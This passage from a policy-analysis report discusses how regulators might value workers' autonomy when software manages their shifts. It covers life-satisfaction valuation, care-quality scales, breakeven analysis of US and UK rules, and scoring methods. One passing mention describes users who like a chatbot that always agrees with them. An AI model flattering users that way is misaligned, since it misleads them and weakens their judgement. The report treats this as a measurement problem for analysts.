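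### Pricing a change in life satisfaction

In wellbeing valuation, researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, without asking about control, and estimate how the answers change with circumstances. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from health policy. The Treasury values a year in full health at £70,000 and divides this by seven, the difference between 8, a typical score in good health, and 1, the score it treats as about as bad as death. The high figure comes from research on how much extra income raises life satisfaction. If prices have risen by about 30% since 2019, the central value is now around £17,000 and the range £13,000 to £21,000.

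The calculation for a rule is

value per worker = share of workers affected × change in life satisfaction × value of one point

The middle term is the hardest to estimate. In *Autonomy in Paid Work and Employee Subjective Well-Being* (2017), Daniel Wheatley used British survey data to show that employees with more control over their tasks and hours reported higher wellbeing. But this finding concerns autonomy in the whole job, and a right to query the software is a small part of that. The correlation may also partly reflect happier people finding it easier to get jobs with more freedom.

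An analyst therefore has to assume an effect. Losing a job typically lowers life satisfaction by half a point or more, so an effect of 0.05 to 0.1 points for a worker who gains a real say over her shifts seems plausible, if perhaps generous. The low estimate of the share affected is 2%, the proportion of workers who ask for reconsideration each year in the running example. A high estimate of 10% would include workers who never ask but make plans knowing they could. The low estimate of the value is 0.02 × 0.05 × £13,000 = £13 per worker a year, and the high estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × £21,000 = £210.

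Nobody could check the low estimate by surveying the whole workforce, because it implies an average rise of only 0.001 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study with the usual 80% chance of detecting that rise would need about 35 million people in each group, but the rule covers only 10 million. Researchers could instead follow the workers who gain a say. They could detect an effect of 0.1 points among those workers with about 3,500 people in each group. They would then need a separate count of how many workers gain a say.

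### Scales that already weight control

Health and social care researchers faced a similar problem when comparing services whose benefits go beyond health. They built questionnaires about quality of life, asked members of the public which answers they considered better or worse, and used these judgments to weight each answer.

ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, has one question on each of five aspects of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The four possible answers on autonomy range from being able to be "completely independent" to being unable to be independent at all. A person who gives the best answer to all five questions scores 1. In the British weights that Terry Flynn and colleagues published in 2015, the best answer on autonomy contributes about 0.19 to that score. Attachment contributes the most, at 0.23, and the two lowest-weighted aspects contribute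 0.18 each.

ASCOT, which English researchers designed for people who use social care, asks about "control over daily life" alongside seven other matters such as food, safety and dignity. Ann Netten and colleagues published its weights in 2012:

| Control over daily life | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much control as I want | 1.000 |
| Adequate control | 0.919 |
| Some control, but not enough | 0.541 |
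| No control | 0.000 |

No other ASCOT question has such a wide range. To get the overall score, analysts add up the weights from all eight questions, multiply the sum by 0.203 and subtract 0.466. Moving from "not enough" control to "adequate" therefore adds 0.378 × 0.203 ≈ 0.077 to a person's score, on a scale where 1 is the ideal state and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Moving from "adequate" to as much control as the person wants adds only 0.016. Control appears to matter most to people who have too little of it, and an average across all workers would hide this.

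The scores still need to be converted into money. For ASCOT, one option is the Treasury's £70,000 for a year in full health. For ICECAP-A, Sebastian Himmler and colleagues (2020) used life satisfaction data to estimate that a year at the top of the scale is worth £66,597. After inflation, both come to a little under £90,000, so this example uses £90,000 for each. It assumes that the 50,000 workers a year whose decisions managers change, or 0.5% of the total, each move up one level of control for a year. On ASCOT, this is worth 0.005 × 0.077 × £90,000 ≈ £35 per covered worker if those workers started with too little control, and about £7 if their control was already adequate. On ICECAP-A, counting the move as a third of the autonomy weight gives about £28 per covered worker. This treats the three steps between the answers as equal, but the published weights make the lower steps larger.

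A single changed shift would rarely improve someone's control for a whole year, so these figures are probably too high. The questions also fit the example badly. Our shop assistant pays her own rent and runs her own life, so she might truthfully call herself "completely independent" on ICECAP-A even though she has nobody to tell about Saturday.

### A range for the example rule

| Method | Main assumptions | £ per worker per year |
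|---|---|---|
| Decision-right experiments | £500 at stake; premium of 2.5% to 16.7%; worker holds a quarter of the decision | 3–21 |
| Payment and acceptance surveys | Worker would pay £1 a month; wants up to 16 times as much to give up the right | 12–192 |
| Wellbeing valuation | 2% to 10% of workers gain 0.05 to 0.1 points | 13–210 |
| ICECAP-A and ASCOT | 0.5% of workers move up one level; £90,000 for a full year | 7–35 |

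The estimates run from £3 to £210 per worker a year, or £30 million to £2.1 billion for all 10 million workers, and the rule's cost of £40 per worker falls inside that range. Other reasonable assumptions would move both ends of the range, which is not a confidence interval because no data were sampled. The rows value largely the same benefit in different ways, so adding them together would double-count it. For example, a worker's gain in life satisfaction from being able to change a shift already includes the value of being able to change it.

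A one-year pilot could narrow the wellbeing estimate by measuring the share of workers affected, which accounts for most of the spread in that estimate. The spread in the survey estimate comes entirely from the choice between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA), and from the ratio between them. A pilot would not settle that choice, so ministers should make it openly before they see the totals. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick whichever measure gives the answer they want.

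### Prices from people who have got used to the loss

All four methods rely partly on people's preferences or feelings, so workers who have got used to losing autonomy may put little or no value on it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports a result that could be misread for this reason. An economist who inferred values from wages might conclude that such workers don't mind being managed by AI, when they may have come to expect less from a machine.

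Analysts can reduce the problem of adaptation by asking people who have recently experienced both situations, such as workers who moved from a warehouse with a supervisor to one with scheduling software. People also don't always adapt. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an experiment on AI support for decisions, people who kept a choice felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful, and the difference grew as the experiment went on. But this was only one experiment, and people who lost the choice made more accurate decisions because the AI was good at the task, which an employer would count as a productivity gain.

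Autonomy is harder to value when users like what weakens them, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data suggest some do. If an analyst asked these users what they would pay for protection, many would offer nothing, and some might want compensation for losing a chatbot that always agrees with them.

One way to value autonomy is to find out what people want before the software can influence them. In Schleef's (2026) study of recommendation algorithms, participants first revealed their preferences, then chose from options ranked by an algorithm that was either biased or served their interests. When the algorithm was unbiased, they chose options that ranked higher by their earlier preferences. When they had to choose between two algorithms at a cost, their willingness to pay for better recommendations varied widely. Because the benchmark came from the participants, the analyst did not have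 to overrule them on what was good for them. For a chatbot, researchers could ask users what kind of advice they want, show them a month later what they got, and then ask what a better version would be worth to them.

That approach works less well for values that change slowly, since there is no special reason to favor people's earlier preferences over their later ones. Regulators also shouldn't use it to dismiss everyone who likes to delegate. More than a quarter of the people in the lottery experiment paid to have a stranger choose for them, and no chatbot had flattered them into doing so. An estimate has to subtract what such people would lose if a rule forced choices on them. They would lose little under the example rule, because it only lets workers ask.

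### What a personal price leaves out

Some philosophers object to pricing autonomy at all. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that certain goods cannot be compared with money, and that refusing to make the comparison is part of valuing them. Someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum has failed to understand what friendship is. Perhaps the same is true of running one's own life. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) raises a related worry that rights-based harms, such as loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. A tax has to set a rate for each unit of harm, and a firm that pays it may continue causing the harm.

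The objection is strongest for the whole of a person's autonomy. No sum would compensate someone for living entirely under another's direction, and scaling up the £210 figure to produce one would be meaningless. The objection is weaker for small changes, because people do accept jobs with less freedom for better pay. The shop assistant might give up her say over one Saturday for £60 without misunderstanding what she is giving up. Putting a value on that say also does not oblige anyone to sell it, just as governments can value small reductions in the risk of death while still prosecuting murder. A regulator who declines to set a price on small losses will still approve some rules and reject others, and those decisions imply a price that nobody has examined.

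Even a good estimate of what workers would pay for their own autonomy can miss its value to others. If one nurse's request reveals that the scheduling software never gives part-time staff a weekend off, the whole ward gains, but her survey answer covers only her own shifts. The US Justice Department dealt with a similar gap in 2010, when it assessed rules on wheelchair access. *The “Relationship Premium”* (Kimball-Stanley, 2018) recounts that the department considered "insurance" values, for people who may never need a ramp but are glad to know it would be there, and "existence" values, for people who prefer to live in a country that provides one. Kimball-Stanley would also count the value to people close to the person affected, such as a parent who watches a child in a wheelchair cross the stage at graduation.

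For the example rule, suppose that 45 million adults outside its scope would each pay 50p a year to live in a country where nobody's work depends on a decision that no human will reconsider. That adds £22.5 million, or a little over £2 per covered worker. This is a small addition, but the 50p is a guess, and £5 each would add over £22 per covered worker. Analysts have to be careful not to count benefits twice, because people who say they would pay for others' benefit may be thinking of gains that the workers have already counted. The Justice Department noted that American guidance leaves out altruism partly for this reason.

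People who can demand reasons from an employer may become better at demanding them from a government, and a democracy needs citizens who do. This civic value of autonomy may not be a preference, and no method in the table would detect it, because it might benefit people who have never thought about it and would pay nothing for it. Kimball-Stanley mentions one alternative, in which small groups of citizens discuss an issue and agree on a value. Such a group could hear from the nurse and from the employer who pays for the reviews, and its members could consider what kind of workplace they want for other people. The group's figure would still depend on who took part, and some groups might reasonably refuse to give one.

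## Breakeven analysis: how large the unpriced loss would have to be

Breakeven analysis, also known as threshold analysis, calculates how much autonomy would have to be worth for a rule to justify its cost. An official can use it even if they have no estimate of autonomy's value, or only a range as wide as £3 to £210. Many people could say whether a year's control over their shifts is worth more than £40 to them, even though few could put a figure on it.

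### The calculation

The analyst subtracts the priced benefits from the priced costs and divides the gap by the number of units the rule protects:

v* = (C − B) / N

C and B are the monetised costs and benefits for a year, N is the number of people, visits or other units, and v* is the breakeven value per unit. If the true value per unit is higher than v*, the rule is worth its cost. For the example rule, C is £400 million, B is zero and N is 10 million workers, so v* is £40 per worker a year. Counting the £2.5 million value of better shifts lowers v* only slightly, to £39.75. If the rule also reduced staff turnover and saved employers £100 million a year, v* would fall to about £30.

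At about £17,000 per point of life satisfaction, the £40 equals 0.0024 points on the 0-to-10 scale, averaged over all 10 million workers. Nobody would notice a gain that small if it were spread evenly, but most workers may gain nothing while a few gain much more. If only the 2% who ask for reconsideration benefit, each has to gain 0.12 points for the rule to break even, about a quarter of the half-point that people typically lose when they lose their jobs. If 10% benefit, each has to gain 0.024 points. If a real say over her shifts is worth 0.05 points to a worker, the rule breaks even once 4.7% of the workforce has such a say. Officials could find out whether the share who benefit is nearer 2% or 10% much more easily than they could put a value on autonomy.

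The £40 is within the range of estimates for the rule, but it is higher than every estimate from the decision-right experiments and the care questionnaires. An official who approves the rule is therefore relying on the survey or wellbeing figures, or on benefits to people the rule doesn't cover.

### Three official assessments

A slightly fuller version of the formula shows what officials have to know. A rule breaks even when

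N × e × v = C − B

where N is now the amount of harm without the rule, e is the share of it that the rule prevents, and v is the value of preventing one unit. One equation can supply only one missing number. In each of the official cases below, the analysts had figures for everything else.

In 2012 the US government set national standards to prevent, detect and respond to sexual abuse in prisons and other places of detention (Federal Register, 2012). According to *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014), the standards would cost $468.5 million a year. The Department of Justice valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for each adult victim and $675,000 for each juvenile. At those values, the rule would break even if it reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. The department's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment*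 (2012) repeats the breakeven calculation with different ways of valuing the harm and estimating how common it is.

The department did not forecast how many victims there would be with the standards in place. Sunstein thinks it should have explained why 1,671 was a reasonable minimum. He also objects to the lower of the two adult figures, which came from a survey asking residents of one American region what they would pay to prevent a rape. Officials normally value a risk by what the people exposed to it would pay to reduce it. But prisoners have little money, so he considers the higher figure, based on legal compensation for victims, the best available.

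For its 2010 accessibility rules, the same department estimated how often people would benefit but had no price for safety, independence or freedom from humiliation. One requirement added space beside toilets so that wheelchair users could move across from the side, often without help. Where the door opens outwards, the priced costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. The department expected people with the relevant disabilities to use these toilets 677 million times a year, so the unpriced benefits would have to be worth just under 5 cents per use to close the gap. Where the door opens inwards, alterations cost more and fewer people benefit. The gap was $19.14 million over 8.7 million uses, or $2.20 per use.

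The breakeven value was about 45 times as high for one kind of door as for the other. If the department had combined them, the average would have been under 8 cents, which would have hidden the expensive part. An official assessing the example rule should likewise calculate separate figures for large warehouses and small shops if their costs differ much.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against illegal content and content harmful to children. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) used breakeven analysis because officials could price part of the harm but could not predict how much of it the law would prevent. They estimated costs of about £2.97 billion over ten years. To break even, the law would have to reduce the priced harms by an average of 1.3% a year (range 0.9% to 1.7%), worth £345 million. The department did not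 count these possible benefits in its net total.

It also calculated that benefits would be 2.3 times the costs if harm fell by 3%, and 3.8 times if it fell by 5%. These ratios restate the breakeven result (3 divided by 1.3 is 2.3), so they add no evidence for the law or for a 3% fall in harm.

The required reduction had been higher in earlier assessments. In *The Online Safety Bill*, an assessment of the draft law, officials put it at 3.1%, worth about £201 million a year. According to *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), it was 2.1% for the later Bill, before it fell to 1.3%. The percentage fell even though the yearly benefit the law needed to break even had risen by more than two-thirds since the draft, because the estimate of the harm had grown faster, from about £6.5 billion a year (£201 million divided by 3.1%) to about £26.5 billion. Officials had new data and had changed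 the list of harms they priced. A regulator who expresses a breakeven point as a percentage of estimated harm should therefore also publish that estimate.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls its approach very conservative and thinks the true breakeven point is probably much lower than 1.3%. It priced only seven kinds of harm and left out others, such as terrorism. But it also described the costs to privacy and freedom of expression without pricing them, and including them would raise the breakeven point. For example, if a platform deletes lawful posts as a precaution, its users have less control over what they read and write.

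The example rule has unpriced costs of this kind too. Suppose a million workers, like the nurse who now waits until Monday for a shift swap, would each pay £20 a year to avoid the delay. That adds £20 million to the costs and raises the breakeven value to £42.

| Rule | What officials had a figure for | What they solved for | Breakeven point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison standards | Value of avoiding abuse, per victim | Victims spared | 1,671 a year |
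| Toilets with doors opening outwards | 677 million uses a year | Value per use | Just under 5 cents |
| Toilets with doors opening inwards | 8.7 million uses a year | Value per use | $2.20 |
| Online Safety Act | Total value of seven harms | Share prevented | 1.3% |

In every case in the table, officials had a price for the effect, a forecast of it, or both, but they usually have neither for effects on autonomy.

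### Whether officials can judge the answer

Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews major regulations, argues that breakeven analysis makes officials state their assumptions. In his view, it works best when they can set a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If a rule costs $1 million and will prevent at least 20 prison rapes, each valued at $300,000 or more, the benefits are at least $6 million, and officials don't need a more exact figure. An upper bound below the cost can likewise rule a proposal out.

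For the example rule, a reasonable floor is 25p per worker, the value of the better shifts alone. For a ceiling, an official might assume that nobody earning £22,500 a year would give up more than 1% of it, or £225, for a right to query the rota. If the rule cost £2 million a year, it would break even at 20p, below the floor, and should go ahead. If it cost £3 billion, it would break even at £300, above the ceiling, and should not. The example rule's breakeven of £40 falls between the two, so the official still has to make a judgement.

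When officials have no bounds on the value of an unpriced effect, Sunstein suggests comparing it with effects that already have a price. At the time he wrote, American agencies valued a statistical life at about $9 million, a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. The value of a statistical life could serve as a ceiling for most harms short of death. If no comparison helps, officials can at least publish the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost, so that others can check them later. Sunstein concedes that in such cases breakeven analysis may be little more than a hunch.

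One of his own examples shows how little breakeven analysis can settle. Suppose a financial rule costs $5 billion and is meant to prevent a crisis. If a crisis would cost $150 billion, the rule has to reduce the chance of one by 3.3 percentage points, which seems a lot for a single rule. If a crisis would cost $3 trillion, a reduction of less than 0.2 points is enough. Economists' estimates of the cost of a crisis span an even wider range, and nobody knows how much one rule reduces the risk.

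Agencies turn to breakeven analysis because they can't make a reliable estimate, and Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts in *Breaking Bad?* (2014) that their highest and lowest figures will be much more reliable. He accepts that a range is easier to state than a single number. But officials tend to make the range too narrow, especially when they all agree, and so miss unlikely disasters such as a tsunami that causes a nuclear meltdown.

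Suppose there is a 90% chance that the right to reconsideration is worth £10 per worker, and a 10% chance that it is worth £400 because AI is about to take over most decisions at work. The rule's benefit will probably fall short of £40, but its expected value is 0.9 × £10 + 0.1 × £400 = £49. It would therefore be a mistake to reject the rule because it will probably fall short.

Farber criticises comparisons even more strongly. Sunstein wrote that it would be difficult to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a human one. Farber replies that the $9 million value placed on a human life comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, whereas an otter's value lies in things like tourism and the health of an ecosystem. He likens this to comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange, and would not be surprised if a blue whale turned out to be worth more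 than $9 million. Farber adds that an official who relies on such intuitions is in effect running a willingness-to-pay survey with a tiny sample of officials, when a bus driver's answer should count for as much as hers.

This criticism applies to some comparisons for autonomy. A wage measures what an employer pays for time, and a worker may have other reasons to care about who decides her Saturdays, so converting the £40 into 160 minutes of pay doesn't show that it is modest. A better comparison would be the pay that similar workers give up to get jobs with fixed shifts.

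Another weakness is that breakeven analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, while regulators usually have several versions of a rule to choose from. When the prison standards passed so easily, some people asked the Justice Department to make them stricter, and it refused for reasons that Farber finds dubious. He thinks the method made refusing easier because it reduced the choice to adopting the proposal or doing nothing. Officials can avoid this by calculating a separate breakeven value for each increase in strictness. If a stronger version of the example rule, with a 48-hour deadline for answers, cost £600 million, the extra £200 million would have to buy each worker another £20 of benefit. Officials would have to judge whether that £20 was plausible separately, even if the first £40 was good value.

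Farber also points out that Sunstein offers no evidence that breakeven analysis leads to better decisions, such as follow-up studies showing that the benefits of approved rules reached the breakeven point. One of Farber's alternatives is a weighted average of the best and worst plausible outcomes, with the weight reflecting how pessimistic the decision maker wants to be. With £3 and £210 as the extremes, the example rule is worth £40 or more unless the low figure gets over 82% of the weight. An official may find it no easier to choose that weight than to choose a value for autonomy, but she has to consider both ends of the range.

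Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, the law professors who counted how few regulations come with full figures, want agencies to go further than a threshold, by stating their best estimate of an uncertain benefit and revising it as evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator's first estimate for the right to reconsideration is £50, give or take £20, and a pilot then gives £30, give or take £10. A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

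(50/20² + 30/10²) / (1/20² + 1/10²) = £34

The regulator would have approved the rule before the pilot and would now have reason to reconsider. A regulator who had said only that the value was "probably above £40" would have had nothing to revise. But the initial £50 estimate may be little better than a guess, and people may forget that once it is published. Publishing the breakeven value next to it reduces this danger, because readers can see how far wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision.

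### Who counts as protected

In the accessibility case, the Justice Department could forecast how often people would use a toilet. It is much less clear whom the example rule protects. It covers 10 million workers, but if a third of them can already get a manager to change the rota, it gives something new to only 6.7 million. And if only changed decisions count, it protects 50,000 of them. The cost is the same in every row of this table:

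| Unit | Number a year | Breakeven value |
|---|---|---|
| Working days of covered workers | 2.2 billion | 18p |
| All adults, in or outside the rule's scope | 55 million | £7.27 |
| Workers covered | 10 million | £40 |
| Workers with no existing way to appeal | 6.7 million | £60 |
| Requests for reconsideration | 200,000 | £2,000 |
| Changed decisions | 50,000 | £8,000 |

A campaigner for the rule would quote the 18p and an employers' association the £8,000, both correctly calculated. The shop assistant might give up her say over one Saturday for £60, so nobody could defend £8,000 for one changed shift. The case for the rule therefore has to depend on workers who benefit without ever changing a shift, because they can plan knowing that they could change one, or because managers take more care when someone may ask for reasons. The £2,000 raises a different question, because staff costs in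 the example come to £150 million, or £750 for each request. An official should ask employers why a conversation about a rota costs so much.

Sunstein warns against dividing a cost into very small pieces. An employee who uses a toilet at work twice a day, 300 days a year, makes 600 visits, so $2 a visit comes to $1,200 a year. In Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits*, Farber makes a related point with a project that would kill a thousand sea otters. People may react differently when asked whether to spend $5 million to save the otters than when asked whether ten million people should each contribute 50 cents, though the total is the same. He suggests that officials learn from the designers of willingness-to-pay surveys, who have found that some ways of asking get more meaningful answers than others.

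Splitting a rule into smaller ones can hide its costs as well as its benefits. If a department split the example rule into 20 rules costing £20 million each, each would break even at £2 per worker, though the total would still be £40. Officials who object to leaving 20 small losses of discretion uncounted would be inconsistent if they accepted 20 small costs because each is only £2 per worker.

### How much of the loss the rule prevents

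The £40 is the value that each worker must get from the rule. It is tempting to read it as the value of autonomy itself, but that would be true only if the rule protected it completely. If the rule prevents a share e of the loss, the breakeven value of full protection is

v* = (C − B) / (N × e)

A right to ask for reconsideration may achieve little, because managers may confirm what the software decided and workers may be afraid to ask. If the rule prevents only a tenth of the loss, full protection has to be worth £40 ÷ 0.1 = £400 per worker a year for the rule to break even.

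An official should compare this £40 with the value of full control, which in the estimate based on experiments was £12.50 to £83.50 a year (2.5% to 16.7% of the £500 at stake). The £3 to £210 range is the wrong comparison because those estimates already allow for how much the rule achieves. At £83.50, the rule breaks even only if it gives her about 48% of the decision, nearly twice the quarter assumed earlier. At £12.50, even full control would be worth less than £40.

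Preventing a tenth of the loss could mean that every worker recovers a tenth of the control she has lost, or that one worker in ten recovers all of it. The formula gives £400 in both cases. But on the ASCOT care scale, moving from too little control to an adequate amount was worth almost five times as much as moving from adequate control to all that a person wants. If the one in ten are the workers with the least control, £400 for each of them is easier to justify.

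The formula also takes the productivity figure as given, though researchers often can't say how much of the time saved by AI becomes output. In the example, £250 million of the cost is lost output and £150 million is staff costs. The next table halves and doubles the lost output and leaves the staff costs unchanged.

| Lost output | Total cost | Prevents the whole loss | Prevents a quarter | Prevents a tenth |
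|---|---|---|---|---|
| £125 million | £275 million | £27.50 | £110 | £275 |
| £250 million | £400 million | £40 | £160 | £400 |
| £500 million | £650 million | £65 | £260 | £650 |

The breakeven value of full protection ranges from £27.50 to £650, and a reasonable official could make the assumptions behind either figure. Effectiveness affects the result more than lost output does. Reducing effectiveness from full protection to a tenth multiplies the breakeven value by ten, while moving from the lowest estimate of lost output to the highest multiplies it by about 2.4. Officials usually put far more work into estimating the cost than the effectiveness.

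Timing also matters when the loss is gradual. Suppose employers pay £400 million a year for ten years, but workers would have kept most of their discretion for the first five years without the rule, so it benefits them only from the sixth. At a discount rate of 3%, the costs have a present value of £3.41 billion. For five years of benefits to cover that sum, each worker must value the rule at about £86 a year in those years. Benefits after the tenth year would lower this figure, but many assessments would not count them.

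### What to publish with a breakeven value

Readers cannot tell from a breakeven value alone whether it is high or low. Officials should therefore publish the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for the effect, with their reasons, and mention any small chance of a much larger loss. If both values are on the same side of the breakeven value, officials can conclude whether the effect exceeds it. If the breakeven value falls between them, officials should say so plainly and not describe the rule as having "passed".

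Officials should be equally open about the units. Reporting a total, a figure per person covered and a figure per person who benefits takes three lines and makes it hard to present a rule as cheaper or more expensive than it is. Officials should also choose the units before they see the results.

Officials should state what share of the loss they expect the rule to prevent and give their evidence, even if it is only a small pilot or experience with a similar right. Without such a forecast, a breakeven figure like 1,671 victims or 1.3% of online harm is a target that the rule may or may not reach. Officials can test the rule against that target by promising to measure the result after two or three years and to review the rule if it falls short.

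Comparison cases should measure the same kind of thing as the unpriced effect, and preferably by the same method. For workers' control over shifts, that could be the pay people give up for predictable hours or the change in life satisfaction after they gain a say. The value of a statistical life would be a poor choice, since almost any workplace right would look cheap beside it. An entry for the example rule could then read:

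The rule costs £275 million to £650 million a year, depending mainly on how much output employers lose. It covers 10 million workers, and officials expect 2% to 10% of them to gain a real say over their shifts. To break even, the rule must be worth between £275 and £3,250 a year to each worker who gains that say. This equals 0.02 to 0.19 points of life satisfaction. By comparison, losing a job typically lowers life satisfaction by half a point or more. A one-year pilot will measure the share of workers who gain a say and the change in their life satisfaction.

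## Weighing autonomy without a price

Some regulators would rather not express a worker's control over her shifts in pounds, even as a breakeven value. They can still weigh it by describing the loss precisely enough for a minister to set it against the cost, or by scoring each option for autonomy and productivity and stating how much each score counts.

### Describing the loss precisely

In 2011 President Obama's Executive Order 13563 authorised American agencies to consider "human dignity" when assessing regulations. Agencies that mention dignity usually do so in a phrase. In *Dignity and difference* (2014), the legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky cites an assessment of limits on toxic air pollution that refers to deaths involving "loss of dignity and personal control", and asks what loss of dignity means in a death from air pollution. Without an answer, the public cannot judge or dispute the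 claim.

Dignity and autonomy differ, since an employer can humiliate a worker without limiting her choices. But neither has a market price, and officials tend to describe both vaguely, so much of the argument about one applies to the other.

Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, argues that a price would not remove the vagueness, because people rarely gain dignity separately from other things. The Justice Department's breakeven figure of 5 cents per toilet visit, for instance, covered safety and independence as well as freedom from humiliation. Even if a survey showed that people would pay more than 5 cents, we still wouldn't know what dignity was worth to them. Autonomy has this problem too, since a worker who wants a say over her rota also wants a better rota. But experimenters have separated the value of choosing from the value of the outcome by offering people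 lotteries they valued equally, and on average people still paid to choose. This part of Bayefsky's argument is therefore weaker for autonomy than for dignity.

Bayefsky's more serious objection is that a price, however high, is the wrong kind of value. She thinks that valuing certain things properly means, in part, not thinking of them in terms of money. Joseph Raz argued something similar about friendship. She also worries about figures from one setting being used in another, as would happen if an official applied the value of a say over shifts to a decision about someone's disability benefits. Juries award money for death and injury, but Bayefsky replies that damages also serve other purposes, such as deterring future offenders.

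Arden Rowell, another legal scholar, points out that people spend money to protect things they consider priceless, such as a child's life. Rowell would have agencies measure that spending and use it as a partial value, instead of acting as if people would pay nothing. Bayefsky answers that refusing to state a price is not the same as setting it at zero. She is right in principle, but an unpriced loss and a loss priced at zero produce the same net benefit in a summary table, so her approach depends on decision makers reading past the total.

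A minister who approves the example rule at £400 million a year also seems to imply that it is worth at least £40 per worker. Bayefsky accepts that officials have to weigh dignity against money, but denies that this puts a price on it. Someone who buys a coat gets the equivalent of what they paid, but when officials give up a protection because it costs too much, the people affected lose something that the saving does not replace. Bayefsky calls this loss a "moral remainder". The idea is useful for gradual harms because a department that rejected the example rule as too expensive would keep the workers' loss on record, and the next assessment could start from that record.

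Her alternative is "qualitative specificity", which means describing in words what is at stake in a particular case and how serious it is. For the example rule, officials would state who is affected, what changes for them and how much it matters. An entry could read:

Of the 10 million workers covered, about 6.7 million have nobody who can change a decision that software makes about their shifts or tasks. If a shift clashes with a hospital appointment, they cannot explain this to anyone who can act on it. For most of them this is an occasional annoyance. It is serious for those who look after someone else and whose shifts change at short notice, because they may have to choose between keeping their job and caring for that person. The rule gives all of them someone to ask, and officials expect managers to change about one in four of the decisions workers question. Around a million workers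 will wait longer for shift swaps that software now approves at once.

An employers' association could challenge almost every sentence of this entry. It might show that supervisors already sort out emergencies by phone, or that fewer than 6.7 million workers lack a way to appeal. A trade union could ask how many of the workers are carers, a number the entry omits but officials could find without pricing anything. A claim like "the rule will enhance workers' autonomy" is too vague to challenge in these ways.

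Posner argues in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* that an agency could use dignity to justify almost any limit on pollution, because pollution of all kinds sends people to hospital, where treatment can be undignified. Little would then be left of cost-benefit analysis. He also suspects that dignity can have a price, at least sometimes. Claims about autonomy can be stretched just as easily, because nearly every rule changes what somebody is free to decide. Bayefsky replies to critics who find description too indeterminate that it gives as much certainty as there is, whereas a price gives a definite figure for something else. Her reply answers the complaint about precision better than the complaint about stretching. Officials can limit the stretching only if they are as strict about how serious a loss is as about who is affected, and are willing to write "an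 occasional annoyance" when that is the truth.

On Bayefsky's reading, Sunstein lets unpriced dignity decide the matter when the priced costs and benefits are fairly close, but not when they are far apart. They are very far apart for the example rule, which would cost £400 million and produce better shifts worth £2.5 million. A minister who approved the rule because of the entry above would be relying almost entirely on that description, and should say so.

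### Scoring the options

Descriptions become hard to compare when a department has several versions of a rule. Multi-criteria analysis deals with this by scoring options on several criteria and combining the scores with stated weights. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) sets out the steps. Officials first agree on the criteria with experts and stakeholders. On each criterion, they give the best option 100 and the worst 0, and place the others in between. The participants then meet with a trained facilitator for at least half a day to debate the scores, and they can drop any option that comes last on every criterion. After that, they set the weights, multiply each score by its weight, add up the results for each option, and check whether different weights or scores would change which option ranks first.

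Suppose a department compares the example rule with doing nothing and with a ban on AI decisions about shifts and tasks:

| Option | Productivity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 |
| Right to human review | 60 | 70 |
| Ban | 0 | 100 |

Having no rule scores zero for autonomy because it is the worst of the three options on that criterion, not because it leaves workers with no autonomy. The ban's 100 is also a net score, so the participants should have allowed for the nurse losing her midnight shift swap under a ban too.

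If w is the weight on autonomy, between 0 and 1, productivity gets the remaining 1 − w. The totals are

no rule: 100(1 − w)

human review: 60(1 − w) + 70w = 60 + 10w

ban: 100w

Human review beats no rule when 60 + 10w > 100 − 100w, which means w > 40/110, or about 0.36. It beats the ban when 60 + 10w > 100w, which means w < 60/90, or about 0.67. Human review scores highest at any weight between those two; at 0.5, for example, it scores 65 and the other options score 50 each. Two participants who set the weight at 0.4 and 0.65 can therefore agree on the rule even though they disagree a good deal about autonomy.

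They would have more reason to argue about human review's autonomy score of 70. Human review needs a score above 40 to be the best option at any weight on autonomy. If managers mostly confirm what the software decided, it might deserve only 35, and then some people would prefer no rule and others the ban, but nobody would prefer human review. As a rough check, on the ASCOT care scale, moving from too little control to "adequate" control covers 82% of the distance to having as much control as one wants. A score of 70 or even 80 is therefore reasonable if the right to review gives workers adequate control, which a pilot could test.

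British officials may use this method only to narrow a long list of options. The UK government's 2026 *Green Book* recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", which it says lacks an objective basis, but allows a version with stricter weights at this stage. To choose from the shortlist, officials must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* keeps cost out of the scoring and compares it with the weighted benefits afterwards. The example above already scores productivity, which accounts for most of the cost, so an official who then deducted £400 million from the winner would count most of that cost twice.

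### What a weight refers to

The stricter version uses "swing weights", which depend on both the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion and how much people care about it. In the UK guide's example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety. But if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

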